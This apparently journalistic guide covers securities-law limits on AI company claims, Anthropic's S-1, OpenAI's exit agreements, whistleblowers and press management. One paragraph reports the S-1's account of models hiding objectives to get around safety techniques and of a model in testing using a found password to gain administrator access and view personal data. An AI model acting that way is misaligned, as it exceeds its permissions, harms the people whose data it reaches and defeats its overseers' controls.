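In the United States, it is illegal for anyone to deceive investors about a material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. This applies to private companies as well as listed ones, and to podcasts as well as filings. To win a case under the main anti-fraud rule, investors have to show that the speaker lied or was reckless. Two kinds of statement are fairly safe:

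- **Puffery** is praise too vague to be proved false, such as calling a model "amazing". In 2019 a federal appeals court threw out a lawsuit over the health insurer Cigna's statements about its commitment to integrity and compliance, which it considered too generic for investors to rely on. "We take safety extremely seriously" would probably get the same treatment.
- **Forward-looking statements** are forecasts and plans. A 1995 law gives listed companies a safe harbour from private lawsuits over them. The company has to label the forecast and add meaningful warnings, or else the investor has to prove that the speaker knew it was false.

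The safe harbour for forecasts doesn't cover initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares to the public. It also doesn't cover companies that don't yet file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), so OpenAI can't rely on it. Courts have developed a similar rule that specific warnings can stop a forecast from being misleading. This gives a company preparing an IPO a strong reason to write long warnings.

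A company that wants to sell shares to the public must first file an S-1, which describes its business, finances and risks. If the S-1 contains a materially false statement or omits something required, buyers can sue without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. The company has almost no defence, even for an honest mistake, but directors, the executives who sign it and the banks that sell the shares can escape liability by showing that they investigated properly.

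Opinions get some legal protection, but in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in a case about the pharmacy company Omnicare that even a sincere opinion in a registration statement can mislead if the company leaves out facts that undercut it. "We believe our safeguards are effective" could therefore be misleading if the company left out its own test results that suggested otherwise.

The law also limits publicity before an offering, so that executives can't excite buyers before they can read the facts in the S-1. Anthropic (2026) announced in June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, but it gave no price or number of shares and cited the rule that permits such short notices. Once the S-1 is public, executives can pitch to investors, but written offers generally have to be made through the prospectus, the part of the filing meant for buyers. In 2004, Playboy published an interview with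 Google's founders shortly before the company's IPO, and Google had to add the interview to its prospectus.

Executives can still discuss some subjects under these limits. In September 2026, when the SEC already had the draft, Amodei called for slower AI development and took reporters' questions at the White House. A "quiet period" is a good reason for an executive not to forecast revenue, but a poor reason to refuse to discuss a safety incident.

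### Cases over exaggerated AI claims

In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, which sold an AI system for taking drive-through orders, had misled investors, but the agency fined no one. Presto had claimed that its product eliminated the need for human order-takers, when people had to intervene in the vast majority of orders.

Three months later, federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. Saniger had raised more than $40 million from investors after telling them that AI completed purchases for the app's users. Prosecutors alleged that the app's automation rate was effectively zero and that workers overseas made the purchases by hand.

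Both companies were tiny compared with a frontier developer, and investigators could test their claims by counting orders. A claim that a model "reasons like a scientist" would be much harder to test, but reporters can use the same approach by asking how often a person has to step in.

### Anthropic's S-1

Outsiders knew little about Anthropic's finances until it published its S-1 on 26 October 2026. Before then, an analyst quoted in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* said that "we don't even know how Anthropic tracks" its numbers.

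Anthropic's S-1 filing showed revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 and a net loss of $80.7 billion. Of that loss, $72.4 billion was an accounting adjustment, as The Register explained in a passage quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). Investors held notes that they could convert into shares. The notes became more valuable as Anthropic's valuation rose, and the company had to record the increase as a loss although it had spent nothing. Its operating loss was only $693 million, and by its own adjusted measure it made an operating profit of $1.6 billion.

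Before filing its S-1, Anthropic reportedly told investors that it made an operating profit in the second quarter. Mills warned readers to distrust such claims until the financial documents came out, because the figures excluded stock-based pay. The S-1 largely supported the claim, showing an operating profit of $974 million for the quarter, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026).

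The first version of Anthropic's S-1 didn't include full third-quarter results, and some people accused the company of hiding them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), who is often critical of the company, thought 26 days was too short to prepare them. Anthropic added them a week later, reporting revenue of about $17 billion. The $65 billion run rate it had reported for July is equivalent to $16.25 billion over three months, so revenue can't have grown much in August and September, unless Anthropic calculated the run rate in an unusual way.

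The table compares the filing with what Amodei had said elsewhere. His remark about costs comes from a December 2025 interview that Fortune (2026) reprinted, and his remark about control comes from CBS's *60 Minutes* in November 2025.

| Subject | Amodei, outside the filing | Anthropic, in the S-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | A 10–25% chance that AI destroys humanity | "Concerns have been raised" about "catastrophic or existential risks" |
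| Timeline | Nobel-level AI in two to four years, with 70–80% confidence (March 2025) | AI will "rapidly transform every sector of the global economy" |
| Pace | The industry must improve its most advanced systems more slowly | Success depends largely on developing the best frontier AI |
| Costs | He would rather have the largest revenue than the largest data centre | At least $475 billion in future cloud purchases |
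| Control | "Deeply uncomfortable" with a few people making the decisions | The seven founders control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote |

#### Risk and timelines

Anthropic devoted about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in its S-1 filing to risks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic warned that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

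Anthropic's SEC filing is remarkably candid for a sales document, but Mowshowitz complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it plays down the danger. The sentence that ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes in full supports the complaint about wording, because it attributes the concern to people inside and outside the company without saying whether Amodei, the chief executive, shares it. An investor would learn more about the size of the risk from Amodei's interviews, where he gives it a percentage, although that figure is a personal guess that no auditor could check.

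The filing is better at disclosing past problems. Anthropic described how its models had gained unauthorised access during tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, then changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic also wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Acknowledging that this has already happened matters legally. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed a lawsuit against Google's parent company, Alphabet, to proceed because the company had described a security risk as hypothetical when a problem had allegedly already occurred.

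Anthropic was also clearer with investors about slowing down than Amodei was in his September statement, which left room for doubt about whether the company would slow down by itself. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will take the other steps only if the whole industry does. He also reads the core business plan as using AI to build better AI, which Anthropic says it must achieve to avoid losing to its rivals. Amodei has given dates for powerful AI in interviews, but the filing describes rapid change without committing to any dates.

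#### Costs

Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic must pay much of its $475 billion in cloud commitments regardless of how much its customers use. Chip leases bring the total to as much as $750 billion. Many customers, though, can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in contracted revenue for services it had yet to deliver.

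In February 2026 Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that a company could go bankrupt by buying computing power for demand that arrived a year late. The filing describes the same danger and puts an amount of money on it. It also shows how much Anthropic's position had changed since his remark about data centres. In the same interview he predicted that Anthropic's revenue would probably pass OpenAI's within a year, and it did. Gross reporting can't plausibly explain the whole gap between the two companies' revenue in the third quarter, because that would require cloud providers to keep about 40% of all Anthropic's revenue.

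#### Control

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out who can overrule whom at the company, which chief executives seldom explain fully in interviews. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. On most other matters, a single special share gives the founders 50.1% of the vote while the arrangement lasts. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. New shareholders get more information than the public used to have, but very little power to act on it. They can sell their shares if they dislike an answer, or sue if it was false.

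### Do investors get better answers than reporters?

Anthropic's S-1 gave actual revenue instead of a run rate, and people can sue over the numbers. The filing also contained facts that an executive might not volunteer on a podcast, such as a warning that the Federal Trade Commission's investigation could force changes to the company's models (Curi, 2026, *FTC demands Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

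Private access is less useful than a published document. OpenAI's investors heard from its chief financial officer, yet a figure that was $20 billion too high still circulated among them. Altman brushed Gerstner off even though he was a shareholder. Large investors can question executives privately during a roadshow, the series of pitches before an IPO, while the public gets a polished version of the pitch. In Anthropic's roadshow video, Amodei spoke of creating "an age of miracles", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), though he also said that the company must manage the risks carefully.

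Readers can't ask a filing follow-up questions, and companies can leave a lot out. Anthropic doesn't have to forecast its revenue, estimate the probability of a catastrophe, list its training data or describe every unreleased model. Companies can also black out commercially sensitive terms in the contracts they attach if those terms aren't material. The SEC doesn't vouch for any of the contents, and the cover of the S-1 states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

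Reporters can learn more by reading a company's earlier drafts and its correspondence with the SEC as well as the final document. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* notes that a company must publish its confidential drafts at least 15 days before its roadshow. Anyone can then compare Anthropic's earlier drafts with the October version and ask why a warning changed. The SEC's staff also send companies written questions about their drafts. The agency normally publishes the questions and replies no sooner than 20 business days after the registration takes effect, which for Anthropic means about mid-December 2026 at the earliest.

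## Reporting from documents and insiders

Companies write their own safety frameworks, and their lawyers carefully check their S-1 filings. Investigative reporters look for material companies never meant to publish, such as contracts, internal messages and accounts from people who have worked there.

An investigation usually starts with a source who knows something and, ideally, can document it. The reporter checks that the documents are genuine, then looks for independent evidence that they mean what they appear to mean. Before publishing, the reporter puts the findings to the company and gives it time to reply. Even an evasive reply is worth reporting, because readers can compare it with the documents.

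### OpenAI's exit agreements

When Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, Leike's first public explanation was "I resigned", and former employees said almost nothing about what was going on. In a Vox article on 17 May, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, Kelsey Piper (2024) gave one reason for the silence.

Piper had seen the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing employees. It included a non-disparagement provision that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the provision existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned, which was often worth millions of dollars.

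One former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, had said publicly that he gave up what was probably a huge sum to leave without signing. His account helped corroborate the story because he used his own name and had nothing obvious to gain.

OpenAI didn't reply to Piper in time for publication. Afterwards, a spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so if people refused to sign. Piper's sources thought this was a change of policy, so she asked whether it was. The spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality," which didn't answer her question. The original statement was compatible with everything Piper had reported, because OpenAI wouldn't need to cancel anyone's equity if the threat got nearly everyone to sign.

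The next day Sam Altman apologised on X. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, repeated that OpenAI had never used it, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

### The signature page

Piper's second article, which Vox published on 22 May, tested Altman's statement against hundreds of pages of leaked documents. She found the most important document by following the company's own argument. After a former employee refused to sign his exit agreement and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead told him he wouldn't be able to sell it. That would have made his shares worth little, because OpenAI was a private company and employees could sell only when it arranged a sale.

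OpenAI said its authority came from the incorporation documents of the holding company that handles its equity. Piper read them and found several clauses that gave OpenAI almost unlimited power to take back equity or stop people selling it. The documents had three signatures, all Altman's, and were dated 10 April 2023.

The table compares what the company and its leaders said with the documents Piper obtained. The statement by Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, comes from a leaked message to staff.

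| Statement | Document | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Altman: he didn't know | Incorporation documents with his signature, under which people who didn't sign a release would lose their vested equity | Whether he had read the clauses |
| Kwon: the team noticed the provision about a month ago | A termination letter with his signature, which told the employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep vested equity | Why he hadn't noticed when he signed |
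| OpenAI: it never took away vested equity | A letter telling a former employee that he couldn't join future share sales unless he signed | Who approved the threat, and whether OpenAI ever carried it out |

Altman's signature shows that he formally approved the terms and had the opportunity to know about the clauses. He still may not have known about them, since chief executives sign many long documents without reading them, but "I didn't know" is a weaker defence than it seemed on 18 May.

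Piper asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the documents without Altman's knowledge. Kwon replied that the company was sorry for the distress it had caused. Piper asked whether Altman's statement contradicted his signature, and OpenAI didn't respond. When she asked about blocking share sales, a spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", but the threat applied to people who hadn't signed, wherever they worked.

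### How Piper checked the leak

There were several good reasons to trust the documents, although Piper doesn't describe any forensic tests on the files. She had papers from more than one former employee, along with emails in which OpenAI's representatives pressed people to sign. In one email, they gave a departing employee seven days and refused another week. Altman had confirmed the central provision before the second article came out, and OpenAI responded to that article by apologising. Vox also published key documents, later adding three versions of the exit papers, so readers didn't have to rely on Piper's summary.

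Piper still needed to know whether the terms were unusual. An OpenAI representative had told one employee that the company was "just doing things by the book", which a reporter without legal training might have believed. She consulted four experts in employment law, one of whom called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual". Without that check, OpenAI could have dismissed the story as a misunderstanding of standard paperwork.

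### What the reporting changed

OpenAI announced on 22 May that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from the ones they had signed, unless the obligation was mutual. The next day it sent former employees a memo saying it had not cancelled their vested equity and would not, NBC Los Angeles reported. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered most past employees.

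The reporting was probably the main reason for the release of former staff. OpenAI had not announced any such release before the first article, and it acted within six days. The reporting less clearly caused the change to future contracts. Kwon said that his team had found the problem a month earlier, and Altman said that the company was already changing the documents. If they were right, OpenAI might have changed the contracts without the reporting. But the company was still enforcing its seven-day deadline that spring, so it doesn't seem to have treated the change as urgent.

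Piper's articles influenced OpenAI partly through its employees. Bloomberg reported that staff had been raising concerns since the first article appeared. They had a personal interest, because the same terms could apply to them when they left. In Bovens's terms, the press supplied information that people with more power over the company used to impose consequences.

Sutskever and Leike had resigned before Piper published anything, so her articles can't have caused their departures or the end of their team. Piper noted that OpenAI hadn't promised to let people sell their shares if they hadn't signed or had criticised the company.

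Outsiders also found it hard to confirm that the release had worked. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post, pointed out that few former employees had publicly said they were free to speak. It compared the problem to secret government warrants for customer data. Some internet companies used to state on their websites that they had never received one, so they could delete the sentence if they ever did. Former employees can do something similar by saying publicly that no agreement stops them from criticising OpenAI. Until they do, a reporter can't assume from their silence that they have no complaints.

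### Later investigations of OpenAI

In June 2025 two nonprofit watchdogs published "The OpenAI Files", a collection of concerns about OpenAI's governance, leadership and safety culture. According to Nolan (2025), they drew on legal documents, media coverage and insider accounts, and called for reforms as OpenAI moved towards a more profit-driven structure.

A collection like this saves other questioners a lot of work, and it can reveal a pattern that readers of separate articles might miss. But it adds little independent corroboration where it repeats earlier reporting, so someone who cites both an article and the Files for the same claim may be citing one source twice. It is also hard to credit the Files with any particular change at OpenAI, because other critics were asking for similar reforms at the same time.

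In April 2026, The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman that Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz had worked on for 18 months. They reviewed previously unpublished internal memos, interviewed more than 100 people and obtained over 200 pages of documents related to a close colleague of Altman's, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. Their findings about the Superalignment team's computing power were a small part of the article.

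Farrow and Marantz investigated why OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman in November 2023. The board had said only that he was "not consistently candid". In the WNYC Studios interview *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz said they found no single conclusive piece of evidence. Their article instead reported "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", as quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). The main evidence was in memos that Sutskever and Dario Amodei had compiled while working at OpenAI.

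Amodei's notes covered a promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a rival that was closer to building AGI safely, and to help it instead. The promise was his main safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. As the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft had received the power to veto any such merger, Tech Brew reported. People could check this term against the contract, which is much easier than checking whether Altman meant to deceive someone in a meeting.

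The investigation also found that a report that should have been written never was. After Altman returned, the law firm WilmerHale investigated the events behind his dismissal. Farrow said in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that the firm delivered its findings orally, and that the public got only an 800-word press release from OpenAI. An oral briefing leaves no document to leak and is harder for future directors or a court to examine.

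Farrow asked Altman whether anyone had received the briefing besides the two directors who oversaw the investigation. Altman said he believed that everyone who joined the board afterwards had. A person with direct knowledge told the reporters that this was a lie, though Farrow acknowledged that Altman might have been misinformed. It was a good question because each director could confirm or deny having received the briefing.

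Altman spoke to the reporters more than a dozen times. He attributed some of his behaviour to wanting to please people and avoid conflict, which he said had caused problems, particularly earlier in his career. OpenAI disputed some claims, including one that it had recorded a director as abstaining on its conversion to a for-profit business when the director wanted to vote no.

The article had less visible effect than Piper's. Altman was still chief executive in December 2026, and the article did not clearly lead to any policy change at OpenAI. Its evidence was not necessarily weaker. OpenAI could easily withdraw a contract clause within a week, but the obvious remedy for an untrustworthy chief executive is to replace him, which the board had already tried.

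### Insiders who speak openly

Some insiders publish their concerns themselves instead of going through a reporter. In June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI released former staff from non-disparagement agreements, a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies not to enforce such agreements over risk-related concerns, to let staff raise those concerns anonymously, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. Kokotajlo, one of the signatories, told The New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be the first to build AGI.

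Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the group gave few details of what they had seen. A plausible innocent explanation is that even people who are free to criticise a company usually still have to keep its secrets, so they can call it reckless but not describe the experiment that convinced them. The letter was more useful as a proposal for how staff should be able to report problems than as evidence of particular problems.

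By July 2026, signing such a letter had become much easier. More than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including co-founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Fortune (2026). The number later passed 1,300. Signing takes less courage when senior colleagues have signed too, but the large number makes the signatories harder to dismiss as a few disgruntled people.

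Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that September attracted far more attention. Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had worked on training models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused both of "gambling with our lives". Mills reported that the post had over 115 million views within days.

Coxon's argument was narrower than many of the headlines. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure to compete, but not fake. Coxon also said that private companies shouldn't be deciding by themselves whether to build such powerful systems. In his interview with Mills, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he was worried that it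 would have to later.

Coxon also said in his post that the warnings about extinction were "not a marketing stunt". His finances support this claim. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, so he no longer had a stake in its valuation. He still owned OpenAI equity, but accusing OpenAI of irresponsibility would be unlikely to increase its value.

By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned as well. According to Digital Market Reports (October 2026), he called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. Robinson's old job makes him especially useful to question. A reporter could ask him whether any of the reports left out a result he thought the public should know, although he may not be free to answer.

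### Did Coxon bring any evidence?

David Sacks, an investor and close ally of President Trump, raised the best-known objection to Coxon on *All-In*, a podcast he co-hosts. "The media's calling him a whistleblower," he said, "but what evidence has he brought forward that we didn't have?" He called it "all just vibes", according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous Agents*.

Sacks has a point. "Whistleblower" usually means someone who exposes wrongdoing, and Coxon told Mills that he hadn't seen the kind people might expect. Coxon also published no documents and described no hidden incident, whereas Piper's sources gave her contracts.

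An expert's judgement can be evidence too. Coxon had worked with models and colleagues that outsiders can't observe. If a structural engineer quits a project and says the bridge is unsafe, most people would want to know, even if the engineer can't publish the drawings. This comparison somewhat overstates AI researchers' authority, because engineers have seen many bridges stand or fall, while nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction. Coxon's opinion should still count as some evidence.

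Coxon's resignation shouldn't count for much by itself. Frontier developers employ thousands of people, and the most worried are the most likely to resign in public, so one resignation is weak evidence of what a typical employee thinks. Coxon had also spent only four months at Anthropic.

The responses from people who stayed are better evidence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with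 our lives”*).

Hubinger's 10% was the part of his writing that got repeated, but it was probably the least informative. It is a personal estimate, and Nolan notes that a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers had already produced similar figures. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of it.

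His remark about the missing plan matters more, because he leads the company work it describes and has every reason to make that work look good. A reporter who asked Anthropic's press office whether the company had a plan for aligning superintelligence probably wouldn't have gotten such a plain no. So even if Coxon brought no new evidence himself, he prompted a senior colleague to provide some.

An outside organisation could test Marks's claim about senior employees by surveying staff anonymously at several companies and comparing the answers by seniority. Reporters could ask each company whether it would allow the survey.

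Sacks also suggested that groups behind the warnings wanted to shape public opinion in order to create a federal department of AI. Some people who worry about AI openly want one, but that doesn't show whether the warnings are true. Investors in technology companies have an interest in avoiding regulation, which doesn't refute Sacks's point about evidence either.

### Anonymous sources and their motives

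Most insiders don't speak as openly as Coxon. Piper relied largely on former employees she didn't name, who could have lost millions of dollars under the agreements she was reporting on. Farrow pointed out that no federal law specifically protects employees of AI companies who disclose safety concerns.

Farrow had less sympathy for some of his own sources. Many were rich or well-known people who, in his view, risked little by talking, and he blamed their long silence mainly on "cowardice". He contrasted them with national security whistleblowers, who may face prosecution. By the end of his reporting, more people were willing to speak on the record. An early refusal may not be final, so a reporter should keep asking sources whether they will be named.

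Sources may also have something to gain. Sutskever and Amodei, whose memos were central to the New Yorker article, both later founded companies that compete with OpenAI. They wrote the memos before that, which makes a commercial motive less likely. But Sutskever was trying to persuade the rest of the board that Altman shouldn't run the company, so he had reason to choose the most damaging examples. Authenticating his memos shows that he made the allegations, not that they are true. Piper had an easier task because she was trying to prove what the exit agreements said.

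The New Yorker investigation also shows how rivals can feed stories to the press. Farrow received more than half a dozen calls from government officials, investment firms and competitors about lurid allegations concerning Altman's private life. He told WNYC Studios that intermediaries of Elon Musk, some of them paid by Musk, were circulating dossiers. Prominent executives repeated the worst claims to Farrow as common knowledge. He and Marantz investigated the claims for months and found no evidence for them.

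If ten people have heard the same rumour from the same dossier, a reporter who interviews all ten still has only one source. The claimed figure of $70 billion for OpenAI's annualised revenue may have spread this way, from one investor's estimate. Reporters can best guard against this by asking each source how they know. A source who was in the room or has the document is more valuable than several who heard about it secondhand.

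Reporters should disclose a source's interests whenever they can do so without identifying the person. Readers learn much more from "a former employee who now works for a competitor" than from "a person familiar with the matter".

Unfounded allegations can help the person they target. Farrow complained that the rumours about Altman distracted people from criticism supported by evidence, much as Tucker Carlson's accusation about Suchir Balaji's death had crowded out Carlson's own question about copyright. Farrow and Marantz dealt with the rumours by reporting that they had found nothing to support them and that Altman's rivals were spreading them. They also left out some material after Altman persuaded them that it was sensational, even if true.

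## How companies manage the press, and how independent it is

Farrow and Marantz spent 18 months investigating Sam Altman, and few newsrooms can afford an investigation that long. Reporters more often start with something the company offers, such as an interview, a briefing or a blog post. Critics use the term "access journalism" for reporting that depends on a subject's willingness to grant interviews, since the reporter then has a reason to avoid questions that might lead the subject to stop granting them.

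This pressure is weaker for reporters who already have the facts. Altman kept talking to Farrow and Marantz, though he can hardly have expected a flattering article. The two reporters had the memos and could publish without him, so if he had refused, he would mainly have lost the chance to respond. A reporter whose entire story is an interview doesn't have that leverage.

### Interviews, briefings and posts

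The simplest way for executives to influence the questions they face is to choose their interviewers. OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily live talk show about technology and business on which Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had all appeared (The Next Web, 2026). OpenAI (2026) explained its interest in such programmes by saying it had a responsibility to help create "a real, constructive conversation", with "builders and people using the technology at the center". Builders ask good questions about products, but many of them depend on the companies' models, so they have less reason to ask about broken promises.

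Companies also brief reporters before an announcement, often under an embargo, an agreement not to publish until a set time. For example, Altman held a call with reporters about GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. The usual justification is that reporters need time to understand a complicated product, which is true. But on launch day, when most people read about a model, reporters may have little information beyond the company's account. Reporters who break an embargo may lose access to the next briefing.

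Researchers also give journalists advance briefings. At a workshop for journalists in Washington in 2025, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic presented upcoming research on how models become misaligned during training, according to FAR.AI's *When AGI Arrives, Will Journalists Be Ready?* (2025). The organisers said they wanted to connect newsrooms with researchers. Such briefings probably make reporting more accurate, and this research was not flattering to Anthropic, but the company still chose which findings to show.

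When company leaders publish essays and posts, there is no interviewer. Altman presented his long November 2025 post about the government "backstop" as a clarification, and it was informative. But he chose which questions to answer, and nobody could interrupt with a follow-up.

### OpenAI buys a talk show

OpenAI announced in April 2026 that it had bought TBPN, a show with 11 employees and an average of about 70,000 viewers an episode. The price was more than $100 million, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

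Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's chief executive of applications, told staff that "the standard communications playbook just doesn't apply to us". She promised that TBPN would keep choosing its own guests and making its own editorial decisions, and said the agreement explicitly protected this. Altman posted that he didn't expect the hosts to "go any easier on us", as Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) reported.

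In the same message, Simo said she wanted to use the team's talent for communications and marketing outside the show. She also placed TBPN in OpenAI's strategy organisation, under the veteran political strategist Chris Lehane. The hosts are therefore supposed to cover OpenAI independently on air and help it promote AI off air. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had no chief communications officer at the time, and suggested that the company might have bought the show partly to hire its team.

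The price OpenAI paid for TBPN, a talk show, isn't good evidence that it was buying influence, even though it looks high. TBPN earned about $5 million from advertising in 2025 and expected more than $30 million in 2026, so OpenAI may have paid only three or four times the show's expected 2026 revenue. The show wasn't wholly independent of the industry even before the sale. Google's Gemini division sponsored it, and Altman had invested in co-host John Coogan's first company in 2013, according to TBPN Digest's *OpenAI acquires TBPN in deal that preserves editorial independence* (2026).

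The Columbia Journalism Review finds it "hardly surprising" that TBPN's analysis stays close to what the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic want from regulation. It also quotes co-host Jordi Hays, who responded to the Hugging Face breach by saying that fear creates "an opportunity for commercial solutions". But a business show might well have said that under any owner. A better test would be to count how often TBPN invited OpenAI's critics before and after the sale, and compare its treatment of bad news about OpenAI and Google. Anyone with enough time could do this, because TBPN's broadcasts are public.

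### Licensing deals with publishers

OpenAI also pays news publishers for permission to use their articles. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that its work with newsrooms helps them build more sustainable businesses. Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, has defended his magazine's deal by arguing that publishers once reshaped their work to suit Facebook but can now earn money from what they already produce.

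Writers have less say over these deals. The journalist Max Read told the Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2025) that he had asked to exclude an article he wrote for New York magazine from the licensing deal between its owner, Vox Media, and OpenAI. Vox Media's lawyers told him that he couldn't, and that they couldn't tell him what OpenAI would use it for. He signed because he needed the money. He estimated that the article was worth between $5 and $50 to OpenAI.

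The best-known cases don't support the worry that publishers will go easy on a company that pays them. Vox published Kelsey Piper's articles about OpenAI's exit agreements in the same month that Vox Media signed its deal with OpenAI. The New Yorker published Farrow and Marantz's investigation well over a year into a deal between OpenAI and the magazine's owner, Condé Nast. The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, yet it gets some of the harshest criticism for being too friendly to the industry.

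These examples suggest that a newsroom with a strong story and some separation from the business side can publish it despite the deals. Smaller publishers that need the money more might find this harder. The examples don't prove the deals are harmless, because readers never see the stories editors decide not to pursue.

### Subpoenas to critics

An AI company involved in a lawsuit can use subpoenas to compel journalists and campaigners to provide information, though they have no similar power to make the company answer them. In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The nonprofits called the subpoenas overly broad and a form of intimidation.

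The best-documented case involves Encode, a small AI safety nonprofit. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reported that OpenAI served separate subpoenas on Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, in August 2025. Calvin wrote that a sheriff's deputy came to his door as he and his wife sat down to dinner. *OpenAI #15* (thezvi) quotes him as saying that OpenAI asked for all his private communications about SB 53, a California bill on AI transparency and whistleblowers that Encode had worked on.

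Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that the company was intimidating anyone. He said Encode had sided with Musk early in the dispute, and that OpenAI wanted to check for possible conflicts of interest and ties to competitors. He also said using a sheriff was standard procedure and that OpenAI hadn't opposed SB 53, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

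Part of this explanation is reasonable. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block OpenAI's restructuring, and the public should know if a rival pays for criticism. That justifies asking who funds Encode and whether it had dealt with Musk, but it is much harder to see why OpenAI needed Calvin's private messages about a state bill. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which helped compile "The OpenAI Files", complained that his subpoena in effect sought a list of the journalists, congressional offices and former employees his group had talked to about the restructuring. If so, the subpoena could have discouraged the people investigative reporters rely on.

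Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI meant to frighten its critics, but the subpoenas could have that effect anyway, because a small nonprofit has to find time and money for lawyers. Calvin waited about two months to tell his story, until after the governor had signed SB 53, because he didn't want to distract from the bill. A jury later rejected Musk's lawsuit.

### What studies of AI coverage have found

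The best-known figures on industry influence date back to 2018. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018) examined eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British outlets. It found that nearly 60% of the articles focused on new industry products, announcements and initiatives. Musk appeared in 12% of the articles.

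The same study's 33% figure for industry sources has been reported in two ways. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release says that a third of articles relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior executives. A later Reuters Institute review, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, says that a third of the unique sources came from industry. The second version is probably right, because the abstract of the study, Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate*, refers to a plurality of sources. Either way, industry supplied nearly twice as many sources as academia.

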